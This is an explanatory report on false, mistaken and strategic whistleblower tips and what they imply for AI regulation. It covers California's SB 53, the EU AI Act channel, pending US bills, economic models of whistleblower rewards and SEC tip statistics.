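# False, mistaken and strategic tips in whistleblower enforcement, and what they mean for AI regulation

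## What are insider tips, and in what ways can they be bad?

Whistleblower enforcement means enforcing a rule with information from people who saw someone break it. A tip is a report of a suspected violation that a person sends to an authority. Securities regulators and fraud prosecutors in the United States have used tips for decades. Since 2024, lawmakers there and in Europe have been opening or proposing similar channels for tips from people at companies that train advanced AI models. Whoever runs such a channel also receives fabrications, honest errors and complaints meant to hurt someone, and has to work out which reports are useful.

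Rules on AI training rely heavily on insiders because a training run leaves little trace outside the company. A developer trains a model by running data through it on thousands of chips and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights. An outsider can estimate a data centre's power use and, months later, try the finished product. But they would need the company's logs or its employees to find out how much computing power a particular run used, which safety tests staff carried out and whether anyone shelved a bad result.

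It can be hard for outsiders to tell even which companies a rule covers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred million billion billion). The California Legislature told a state department to review that definition every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who falls under it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, named only two developers publicly known to exceed the threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

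Insiders at AI companies have had reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case and the open letter that he and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. The signatories complained, among other things, that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

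### The vocabulary

An insider is someone who knows of the reported conduct through work for or with the accused organisation. Insiders include employees, contractors and the outside evaluators who test a model before its release, although the laws discussed below do not protect all of them.

A reward program, or bounty program, pays a person whose tip leads to a successful penalty or recovery. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known one. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered. The main American qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government. The government may take over the suit, and if it declines, the relator may still pursue the case alone. Some relators, known as data miners, have no inside knowledge and work from public data.

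Triage is the first sorting of tips into those to drop, hold, refer or investigate. Legislators sometimes do some of this sorting in advance. For example, under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the safety incidents that developers report, but it may choose whether to review those that members of the public report.

None of the usual statistics counts bad tips. The denial rate, the share of reward claims that an agency refuses, includes people whose information was accurate but arrived too late to help. The substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that the investigator finds wholly or partly true, comes closer, but it leaves out reports that nobody investigated, and a true report can remain unproven. The outcome of a legal case can also depend on something other than whether the accusation was true. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of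 listed companies who report shareholder fraud. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation cases under it were dismissed, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed parent, regardless of whether the fraud had happened.

### Five ways for a tip to be bad

A false tip is one the sender knows is untrue. For example, an engineer who has just lost his job might tell the state Attorney General that his old employer skipped its biological-weapons tests, even though he has read the results of those tests.

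A mistaken tip comes from someone who believes it but is wrong about the facts or the law. For example, a researcher might add up the chip-hours on an internal dashboard, get a total above 10²⁶ operations and report an undeclared frontier model, without realizing that the dashboard had pooled four unrelated training runs.

Strategic tips are harder to classify because they may be true. The sender mainly wants some advantage other than enforcement, such as harming a rival or gaining leverage over an employer. For example, a manager negotiating her severance might accurately report that her company disclosed a safety incident three days after the legal deadline, while hinting to the company's lawyers that she knows of other lapses.

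Duplicate tips repeat information the agency already has. If a research director admits at a staff meeting that the team cut its testing short, eleven people may write in with the same account. The second letter is useful because it corroborates the first, but the eleventh adds little and still takes time to read.

Other tips are off the subject, as when an employee writes to a hotline for catastrophic AI risk to complain that the company's chatbot gives slanted answers about an election. An off-subject tip can still be serious. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical laboratory that hides test results showing that a model gives excellent help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. Under the draft of SB 53 then before the legislature, an employee who reported this would probably have had no protection, because the draft did not list conventional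 explosives among the dangers it covered.

### Motive and truth

The motive behind a tip doesn't determine whether it is true. A grudge can lead an employee to search logs that contented colleagues never open, and his report of what he finds may be accurate. A safety researcher with no grudge can misread an ambiguous test and report a problem that doesn't exist. An agency will lose true tips if it discards every one from a hostile source, and it will spend its time on errors if it assumes that sincere sources are right.

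Motives are also hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the reason was unrelated, and she denies the allegation behind it. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as one in which almost nobody can prove retaliation. An outsider would find it just as hard to disprove retaliation, and proof either way would not show whether her concerns about the product were sound.

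American whistleblower statutes mostly test what the sender believed and disregard the motive. A common test is "reasonable cause to believe", which requires the sender to have had decent grounds. It is meant to protect many mistaken tips, because people would rarely report anything if they had to be certain first. It also protects the manager in severance talks, whose facts were right. "Good faith" is a looser test of whether the sender was sincere.

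Trade-secret law is an exception, because the insider's purpose matters. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who pass a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as LawAI quotes it. Under that wording, an insider who hands over training documents partly to damage a former employer has a weaker claim to immunity than a colleague who does the same out of worry.

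### Who bears the cost

Sorting tips takes up an agency's staff time, and few people are qualified to sort tips about AI. Judging whether a late change to a training run disabled a safeguard, for example, takes someone who can read the training records. LawAI lists this among the problems SB 53 leaves unresolved, saying that the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise before they can evaluate what insiders send them.

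To respond to a tip, a developer has to pull engineers off their work to reconstruct what happened, pay lawyers, and perhaps show officials material that it guards closely. Even a purely internal report can create some of this work. Under SB 53, a large developer must send anyone who makes an anonymous internal disclosure a monthly update on its investigation, and must present disclosures and responses to its officers and directors every quarter. These duties apply whether or not the disclosure has merit. The law does spare developers one harm by exempting insiders' reports to the state from public-records requests.

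Bad tips also harm honest insiders by delaying the review of their tips, which wait in the same queue as duplicates and complaints about unrelated matters such as elections. A warning about an AI model loses much of its value if an official first reads it after the model's release. During the delay, the insider's employer may be working out who sent the tip.

### Channels open to AI insiders in late 2026

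A law can protect insiders from retaliation (punishment by their employer for reporting), offer to pay them for reporting, or do both. Protection reduces what an honest person stands to lose by reporting, while payment gives honest and dishonest people alike a reason to report. The AI-specific channels now in force offer only protection.

| Law or bill | Status | Who may report | To whom | State of belief | Reward |
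|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those with safety duties | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, internal channel | Reasonable cause to believe; good faith for the internal channel | None |
| EU AI Act tool and Whistleblower Directive | Tool open since November 2025; protection since 2 August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, contractors and former staff included | EU AI Office; national authorities | Reasonable grounds to believe the information true | None |
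| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, pending in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, superiors | Reasonable belief | None |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, superiors | Reasonable belief that federal law was broken | None |
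| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Passed the Senate in May 2026; pending in the House in June | Almost anyone, foreigners included | Commerce Department | No set standard; a knowing falsehood forfeits protection | 10–30% of the fine collected |

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. Their employees have two tiers of whistleblower protection. An older California labour statute, which covers every industry, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. That danger must also be catastrophic, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain listed types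 will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

LawAI points out that "covered employee" could include most of a company's security staff or only part of its safety team, and that the law doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds the law unclear about who can receive tips, including whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

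An insider can meet one of SB 53's two belief standards and fail the other. The researcher who misread the dashboard was sincere, so he may use the company's anonymous channel. If his name leaks and the company punishes him, he has a claim under the new law only if his grounds were also reasonable. The law otherwise favours insiders. If an insider can show that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

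Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, so the law does not allow qui tam suits. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the insider reports the office has reviewed. Until the first one is published, there is no official record of how California's AI tips turn out.

In the European Union, an insider can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, through an anonymous online tool. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), for the tool's first eight months the EU's general Whistleblower Directive covered AI reports only if they touched on matters such as product safety or privacy. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act itself. It requires member states to forbid retaliation,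 but it does not require them to pay whistleblowers.

No U.S. federal statute specifically protects private-sector insiders who report concerns about AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would protect reports of federal violations involving AI, of security failures that could let others acquire the technology, and of a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and H.R. 3460 is its House counterpart.

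Gitau and colleagues, who want the bill to pass, object to that last phrase. An insider would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They also note that researchers at independent evaluation organisations would have no protection against the developer whose model they test, because the developer does not employ them.

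In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broader text, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a draft. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers the same people and recipients as the Grassley bill, but only for violations of federal law. An insider who warned a regulator of a grave but lawful danger would have no claim under the section. An insider who won a retaliation case would get the job back and double back pay as compensation for the retaliation, whether or not the tip led to a penalty.

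Another part of the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. That would probably suspend much of SB 53 but leave California's general labour statute in force. The draft would also impose federal transparency duties, so insiders would still have something to report, but to different people and under a narrower definition.

The one proposal that would pay whistleblowers, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, targets the smuggling of advanced AI chips to hostile countries. A person whose original information led to a fine for an export violation could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if they had submitted the information under penalty of perjury. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and would have to open a formal investigation into every credible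 one.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, a month after a House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page. The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, when whistleblower.law published *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It was not among the three chip bills that were to be attached to the annual defence bill, as listed in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article posted by Senator Banks's office.

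Even if the bill becomes law, it will pay for tips about where chips go, not about what a developer does with them. Neither current law nor these bills offer a reward specifically for reporting AI training violations. An insider who wants money for such a tip has to use a general whistleblower program and show that the conduct also defrauded investors or the government.

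## When does a reward make a false report worth sending?

Opponents of reward programs often argue that the money will attract liars. Several economists have studied this with small mathematical models. In a typical one, an insider decides whether to report a firm, and the firm, anticipating that decision, chooses whether to break the law. The models leave out a lot, but they show when an insider would gain from lying, and why false tips can weaken a law even if the agency has plenty of time to read them.

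### The sender's calculation

Take the engineer from the earlier example, who has lost his job and could tell an agency that his old employer skipped a safety test that he knows it ran. If the agency believes him and fines the company, he collects a reward. Assuming that he cares only about money, he will send the report if this sum comes out above zero:

*(reward × chance that the false report succeeds) − (penalty for lying × chance that the report fails and a prosecutor proves the lie) − personal cost of reporting*

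The whistleblower's personal cost covers lost earnings, hostility from former colleagues and the strain of reporting. He bears it whether or not the report succeeds.

Suppose the fine would be $100 million and the program pays a fifth of it, which is within the range in the chip-smuggling bill. A false report has a 2 percent chance of earning the tipster that $20 million reward, so his chance at it is worth $400,000. If the report fails, there is a one-in-ten chance that a prosecutor proves he lied, and the punishment, including prison, is as bad for him as losing $2 million. The expected punishment is therefore equivalent to losing $196,000. Reporting would also cost him $300,000 in future earnings, so he would lose $96,000 on average by lying. If false reports succeeded 20 percent of the time, he would gain about $3.5 million on average.

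An honest insider makes the same calculation with better odds. Suppose a true report succeeds 40 percent of the time, because the agency sometimes lacks the evidence or staff to act, and an honest sender whose report fails has a 1 percent risk of being wrongly convicted of lying. The lowest reward that makes a true report worth sending is then smaller than the lowest reward that makes a false one worth sending. To attract only true reports, a program has to set its reward between the two.

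| Personal cost of reporting | Reward at which a true report pays | Reward at which a false report pays, if 2% of them succeed | Reward at which a false report pays, if 20% of them succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.03 million | $9.8 million | $0.8 million |
| $300,000 | $0.8 million | $24.8 million | $2.3 million |
| $3 million | $7.5 million | $160 million | $15.8 million |

In every row there is some room between the two rewards, but an agency normally has to offer the same terms to everyone. To get a report from a researcher with $3 million at stake, it must offer at least $7.5 million. If 2 percent of lies succeed, that offer is too small to tempt even a person with nothing to lose. If 20 percent succeed, it is more than nine times what such a person would need, so no single reward could bring in the researcher without also making it profitable for the person with nothing to lose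 to lie.

### The firm's calculation

Agencies and courts sometimes punish innocent firms, so a firm that is considering a violation has to compare two expected penalties. Breaking the rule pays if:

*gain from breaking the rule > sanction × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent)*

This condition comes from the model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2021. If the fine is again $100 million, and the chance of punishment is 40 percent for a guilty firm and 2 percent for an innocent one, the guilty firm expects to pay $40 million and the innocent firm $2 million. Compliance lowers the expected fine by $38 million, so the firm will comply unless it can gain more than that by breaking the rule.

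If the innocent firm's chance of punishment rises to 20 percent, it expects to pay $20 million. The guilty firm still expects to pay $40 million, so compliance now saves only $20 million. A developer that could gain $30 million by skipping a round of tests would run them in the first case but skip them in the second, even though the fine and a guilty developer's chance of punishment are the same in both.

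False tips that succeed weaken deterrence because they get innocent firms punished, which reduces the benefit of obeying the law. False tips that fail still leave firms with legal fees, but if liars accuse guilty and innocent firms equally often, those fees don't make breaking the law more attractive relative to obeying it. The main harm from a failed false tip is the time the agency spends sorting it.

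In this model, a lack of reports weakens deterrence more than either kind of false tip. The $100 million fine would deter gains of up to $40 million if only guilty firms had to fear reports, but it would deter nothing if nobody reported, because Buccirossi and colleagues assume the authorities have no other way to detect a violation. That assumption overstates the need for whistleblowers in a field with regular audits, though it is closer to the truth for AI training runs.

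### Why a higher risk of lies can justify a higher reward

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University, models what size of reward would be best for society. An employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report a violation, truthfully or falsely. Society loses from the hardship whistleblowers suffer and the damage false reports do, but not from the reward itself, which only moves money from one party to another.

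The more whistleblowers suffer for reporting, the more the agency has to pay to keep them reporting and the firm complying, so the best reward at first rises with their hardship. But once the hardship is great enough, society does better to tolerate the violation than to pay people to report it and ruin their careers, and the best reward drops to zero.

Givati finds the same rise and collapse as the risk of false reports grows, though the rise is less obvious. Suppose a firm could gain $35 million from a violation. With the earlier chances of punishment, 40 percent if guilty and 2 percent if innocent, it complies. If the innocent firm's chance rises to 10 percent, compliance saves only $30 million in expected penalties, so the firm breaks the rule. The agency can restore compliance by raising the guilty firm's chance of punishment above 45 percent, and a larger reward does this by persuading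 more witnesses to come forward.

The larger reward also tempts people to lie. But if true reports succeed 40 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent, each extra million dollars adds $400,000 to the expected value of a true report and only $100,000 to that of a false one. Up to a point, then, the extra money brings in mostly true reports. But once the risk of false reports is high enough, a reward large enough to deter the firm would very probably draw a false report too. Givati concludes that it is then better to offer no reward and put up with the violation.

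In a later article, which he summarises in *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Givati asks only how small a reward can be and still deter a violation. Because deterrence is now a fixed goal, the required reward keeps rising as false reports become more likely to succeed. A regulator that relied on this result alone might raise its rewards at the point where, under the earlier model, it should abolish them.

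The later article also implies that minor violations can need larger rewards than serious ones, because deterrence depends on the gain from the violation relative to the sanction. A firm that could gain $10 million and faces a $100 million fine will comply if guilt raises its chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. With a gain of $5 million and a fine of $10 million, the difference has to be more than 50 points, which takes many more willing witnesses. Givati also suggests that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement, since they have more of a career to lose. He notes that none of these factors appear in the rules the SEC and the US tax authority use to set awards.

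Givati also compares rewards with the usual alternative, hiring police and investigators. Investigators use up real resources even if they never make a mistake, while the social loss from a reward shrinks towards zero as false reports become rarer. So rewards are the better tool when the risk of false reports is small. They would lose that advantage at an agency that can't tell true reports from false ones.

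Firms in these models have few ways to respond to a reward program, and other economists have studied some that Givati leaves out. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) examines how an employer might decline to hire a productive worker for fear that the worker will report it. Very large rewards can also reduce whistleblowing because managers stop telling their staff about problems, according to research described in Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In a model by Iwasaki (2018), as the outside reward grows, employees become more likely to raise problems inside the company and then less likely, until internal reporting stops altogether. All three effects would be drawbacks of a generous program even if nobody lied.

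### Balancing the reward against the penalty for lying

Givati treats a penalty for unsuccessful reports as an extension of his model. Buccirossi and colleagues make it central to theirs, on the grounds that every legal system already has laws against perjury and defamation. In the simplest version of their model, there is only one trial. The insider gets the reward if the court convicts the firm and pays the penalty for lying if it acquits.

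In that version, setting the reward equal to the penalty is enough to encourage true reports and deter false ones. The reporter stands to gain or lose the same amount depending on the verdict, and Buccirossi and colleagues assume that the court is right more than half the time, so honest insiders expect to gain from reporting and liars expect to lose. With the 40 percent success rate used above, honest insiders would also expect to lose and would keep quiet. Givati mentions case overload as one reason that true reports fail, and a busy agency could easily act on fewer than half of them.

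A more realistic version has two trials. If the first court acquits the firm, a second court decides whether the insider made the story up. Honest insiders usually escape punishment there, so the penalty falls mostly on liars. The reward can safely be higher if prosecutors are good at proving lies, and it can be lower if courts rarely convict honest people by mistake.

A firm can retaliate against an insider in ways no court will see, such as slowing their promotion or quietly warning other employers about them. In the single-trial version, this raises the reward that works to the penalty plus twice the cost of retaliation. With a penalty of $2 million and retaliation that costs the insider $3 million, that reward is $8 million. If the reward is smaller than the cost of retaliation, nobody will report, however light the penalty for lying.

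Better protection against retaliation makes both honest and false reports less risky to send, so an agency that protects insiders well can offer them smaller rewards. (A summary table in the 2017 working paper gives this effect the opposite sign, but the paper's formulas clearly support the direction given here.) Protection-only laws, such as California's, make lying less risky without giving anyone a financial reason to lie.

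Rewards based on a percentage of the fine can run to tens of millions of dollars, while a fine for lying can't take more than the liar owns. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties behind them, and they suggest that Europe's milder penalties for false reporting may help to explain its resistance to reward programs. I would put more weight on what a liar can expect to gain from a false report than on the penalty.

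In the example with a personal cost of $300,000, doubling the penalty raises the minimum reward that makes a false report worth sending from $2.3 million to $3.1 million. Cutting the success rate of false reports from 20 to 2 percent instead raises that minimum to $24.8 million.

### Why accuracy matters more than strictness

Requiring more evidence before punishing anyone makes more false reports fail, but it also lets more guilty firms go free. Suppose the standard is so strict that only 10 percent of true reports succeed. A $20 million reward is then worth $2 million on average to an honest insider, and one who would lose $3 million by reporting will stay silent. If every potential witness is in that position, the firm can break the rule without risk of being reported.

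Suppose instead the standard is so lax that 60 percent of true reports and 45 percent of false ones succeed. A false report is then worth $9 million before costs, and insiders will report the firm whether or not it breaks the law. Buccirossi and colleagues write in their introduction that the firm will then always break the law. Their formal result is weaker, because a guilty firm is still somewhat more likely to be punished than an innocent one. In this example, the $100 million fine would still deter violations that gain the firm up to $15 million.

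Most of the tools available to an agency move true and false reports in the same direction. Higher rewards and better protection encourage both, while heavier penalties for lying and stricter standards of proof discourage both, though not equally. Greater accuracy is the exception, and its only downside in the model is that it costs money. If investigators and courts make fewer mistakes of either kind, true reports become more rewarding and false ones less so, and a guilty firm has more to fear than an innocent one. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore advise against reward programs in countries with weak or corrupt courts.

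### Selling silence

An insider with damaging information may also be able to sell their silence to the firm. In an extension of the model, Buccirossi and colleagues let the employee approach the company first and accept a bribe, such as a promotion, for keeping quiet. A guilty firm with a 40 percent chance of a $100 million fine would pay up to $40 million to avoid the report. A $20 million reward with the same chance of success is worth at most $8 million to the insider. Both sides gain from any bribe between those amounts, and the agency never hears about the violation.

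The reward would have to be larger than the fine to reliably outbid the firm. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore argue that a program shouldn't require insiders to report internally first, at least where top managers may be the culprits. But in Iwasaki's model, an internal report can stop a violation before it does harm, and a program without this requirement could lose that benefit. Which concern is greater depends on whether the managers who receive the report are responsible for the problem.

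A liar can also demand money from a firm in exchange for not filing a false report. An innocent firm with a 20 percent chance of being punished if reported would pay up to $20 million to prevent the report. The threat is believable if the liar would profit from carrying it out, and harder to believe if false reports rarely succeed. Accurate enforcement therefore protects innocent firms from blackmail as well as from fines.

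### Insiders with other motives

Without a reward, a sender loses on balance, whether honest or lying. An insider who cared only about money would therefore never use California's channel or the EU's, which offer no reward. People who do use them have some other motive, and a model of those channels has to start from it.

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, considered three such motives: clearing one's conscience, doing what is best for society, and hurting the employer. They found that how readily a regulator should follow up tips, and how heavily it should punish the firms it catches, depends on which motive whistleblowers have. In general, the best policy is neither to pursue every complaint nor to set the heaviest possible penalties, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

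Heavier penalties let an employee who wants to hurt the company do more damage with a tip, so they may attract more strategic tips. They may also deter a public-spirited colleague who thinks a small lapse doesn't deserve a ruinous fine. Someone with a bad conscience may feel relief on sending the report, whatever the regulator does with it. To predict the overall effect, a regulator would need to know the mix of motives among its informants, which is difficult in practice.

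### Insiders under threat

Sometimes nobody can check a report, and the firm can punish the person who sent it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this situation as a game between an authority, a potential wrongdoer and one person who can observe the wrongdoing. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the observer if the authority intervenes.

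If the authority intervenes only after a report, every intervention reveals that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then threaten to retaliate whenever the authority intervenes, and the witness can stay safe by staying silent. An authority that follows reports too closely will therefore stop receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that it has to weaken the link between reports and interventions, so that an intervention no longer gives the witness away.

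Suppose insiders report 10 firms out of 100. If the agency inspects only those 10, each inspected firm knows that someone reported it. If the agency instead inspects 7 of the 10, plus 18 of the other 90, an inspected firm can infer only a 28 percent chance that someone reported it. An insider's silence also protects a firm less, because inspectors may come anyway. However, the agency leaves three reports unanswered and carries out 25 inspections instead of 10.

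Blurring also makes it harder to judge a channel by the number of reports it receives. Few reports may mean that firms behave well or that their threats deter reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still learn from reports it can't verify, provided it accounts for how its own policy changes what people are willing to report.

### Honest doubt and limited time

The insider in Buccirossi and colleagues' model always knows whether the firm is guilty. Real insiders often don't, and a reward affects them strongly because penalties for lying don't apply to honest mistakes. With the figures used so far, a researcher who stood to lose $3 million by reporting would gain from doing so once she thought the firm was about one-third likely to be guilty. If she judged the odds correctly, about two out of three reports made at that threshold would be wrong. If she stood to lose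 $300,000, a very slight suspicion would be enough. Buccirossi and colleagues touch on this problem in a footnote quoting the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who expects few outright fabrications in the SEC's program but warns that a large bounty could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious".

The most important thing these models leave out is the agency's limited time. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, every report leads to a trial. Givati models overload as a fixed chance that a true report will fail, which doesn't grow with the number of tips. Heyes and Kapur show that pursuing every complaint can be a mistake even when pursuit uses no resources, so limited resources would be a further reason to pursue fewer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model has only one witness, so there is no queue of reports.

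False and mistaken tips can weaken deterrence as much by overloading an agency as by misleading it. Suppose an agency has just enough staff to investigate every tip, and then false and mistaken tips double the total. If it can't tell them from accurate tips, it will investigate half of the total. A guilty firm's chance of punishment falls from 40 to 20 percent, and an innocent firm's from 2 to 1 percent. The $100 million fine now deters gains of only up to $19 million, slightly less than when false reports succeeded 20 percent of the time, even though no additional false tip has succeeded.

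The delay and neglect also change who reports. If the number of tips doubles again, a true report has a 10 percent chance of success, so the $20 million reward is worth $2 million on average. That is too little for the researcher with $3 million at stake, so she stops reporting, while people with little to lose keep reporting.

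## What happens to the tips sent to US securities regulators?

The SEC pays for tips, and it receives far more of them than it brings cases. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), it received about 27,000 tips from whistleblowers, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year it filed 456 enforcement actions of all kinds, rewarded 48 whistleblowers and refused rewards to 275 people. These numbers don't show what share of the tips were useful, because they count different things, and some of them concern events that happened years apart.

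### From a tip to a reward

Suppose a researcher works for a listed AI company, and the company tells investors that its new model passed a safety test when it had failed. The SEC polices what companies tell investors, though it doesn't regulate how they train AI. The researcher fills in the SEC's tip form. Staff triage the tip and, if it looks promising, refer it to someone who could act on it, such as an investigator in the Enforcement Division.

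Investigators may use a tip to open a new case or to help with an existing one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $2 million to a person whose tip prompted it to open an investigation into a suspected ongoing investment fraud. Another person helped with an existing investigation by explaining complicated transactions and identifying important witnesses and documents.

If a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice online, and the researcher can then claim a reward. Claiming a reward is a separate step from sending the tip, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Staff make a preliminary decision on her claim, which she can contest, and the Commission makes the final decision. Successful claimants in a case share between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

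An accurate tip can earn nothing at any of these stages. Staff may misjudge it on first reading. Investigators may believe the researcher but lack the documents to prove the case, or the company may settle for $800,000, which is below the threshold. Even a tipster who is awarded a share may receive no money, as happened to the person who explained the transactions, because the SEC had not collected any from the wrongdoers by the time of its order.

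The SEC therefore has two kinds of submissions to sort, tips and reward claims. The claims come later, and only in cases that the SEC has already won or settled. Almost everything the SEC publishes about rejection concerns the claims.

A long time can pass between a tip and an award. On 10 October 2024, in the second week of fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded about $12 million to a group of whistleblowers who had met its staff many times during an investigation, so their tip must have arrived in an earlier fiscal year. Many of the tips that will eventually earn awards are still under investigation, so the ratio of the year's 48 award recipients to its 27,000 tips, 0.2 percent, is not a success rate. Payment takes longer still. The SEC paid out $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards.

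### Two people who sent about 33,000 tips

Two people sent so many tips that excluding theirs changes the trend. They sent about 12,000 in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, a law firm's commentary on the earlier figures, reports that they sent about 7,000 in fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
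|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

Tips from everyone except the two people stayed flat in 2024, and Carlton Fields suggested at the time that the program was levelling off. Those tips then rose by more than a third in 2025. The total shows the opposite pattern, growing by almost 40 percent in 2024 and by only 8 percent in 2025, because the two people account for all of the 2024 growth and sent fewer tips the following year.

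If the two people contributed equally in fiscal 2025, each sent about 16 tips a day, weekends included. The SEC has not named them in its reports or described what they sent. Their tips could be fabrications, near-identical copies of one complaint, or honest suspicions about thousands of different share-price movements. Probably nobody could have inside knowledge of so many violations, but the SEC's program also accepts tips from outsiders who analyse public information.

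The SEC also receives complaints from people who aren't seeking whistleblower status and referrals from other bodies. The law firm Orrick (2026) puts the SEC's total intake for fiscal 2025 at 53,753, a record and nearly 19 percent more than the year before. If that total includes all the whistleblower tips, the same two people sent more than a fifth of it.

The burden these frequent tipsters impose depends on whether staff can recognise their tips at a glance, which the SEC hasn't disclosed either. A new office for AI tips would be more vulnerable to them, because far fewer genuine insiders could send it tips. One person's 6,000 tips a year could easily outnumber those from all the insiders combined.

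The SEC's totals are also a poor forecast for an AI channel because of the kinds of tips they include. Whistleblowers classify their own tips, and in fiscal 2025 they labelled 28 percent as market manipulation and 27 percent as offering fraud, which means deceiving people into buying an investment. Traders and cheated investors can suspect either without having worked for the accused. The researcher's tip would belong under corporate disclosures and financials, which made up 11 percent. Two people sent 44 percent of all the tips, so these shares may mostly reflect how they filled in the form.

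### What an 85 percent denial rate means

In fiscal 2025 the SEC made final decisions on 323 people and refused 275 of them, or about 85 percent.

The denial rate can be high even if every tip is true. Suppose six employees accurately report the same accounting fraud. The first letter prompts the investigation and the second explains a set of false invoices. The other four arrive after investigators have the facts. When the SEC posts its notice, all six claim a reward. It pays two and refuses four, for a denial rate of 67 percent.

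Most false tips, however, never enter the calculation. If someone invents a fraud and staff drop the tip, there is no penalty and so no reward to claim. That person would be counted among the denials only if they claimed a reward from some other case, or from a case in which the company turned out to have done something else wrong.

Some people claim rewards in cases that have nothing to do with their tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. These bars are for baseless claims for money, and the original tip may have been true but about another company.

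The SEC lists several common reasons for refusing a reward:

- The information was not voluntary, because the SEC or certain other bodies had already asked the claimant about the subject.
- It was not original, for instance because it didn't come from the claimant's own knowledge or analysis.
- It did not lead to the successful case, either because it never reached enforcement staff or because they didn't use it.
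- The claimant never submitted it to the SEC.

Any of these can disqualify a truthful person. If investigators question the AI researcher about the safety test before she writes to them, she may answer accurately and still get nothing. The tips that staff didn't use probably include some false ones, since staff have good reason to reject those, but they also include duplicates, tips that arrived too late and true tips that staff overlooked.

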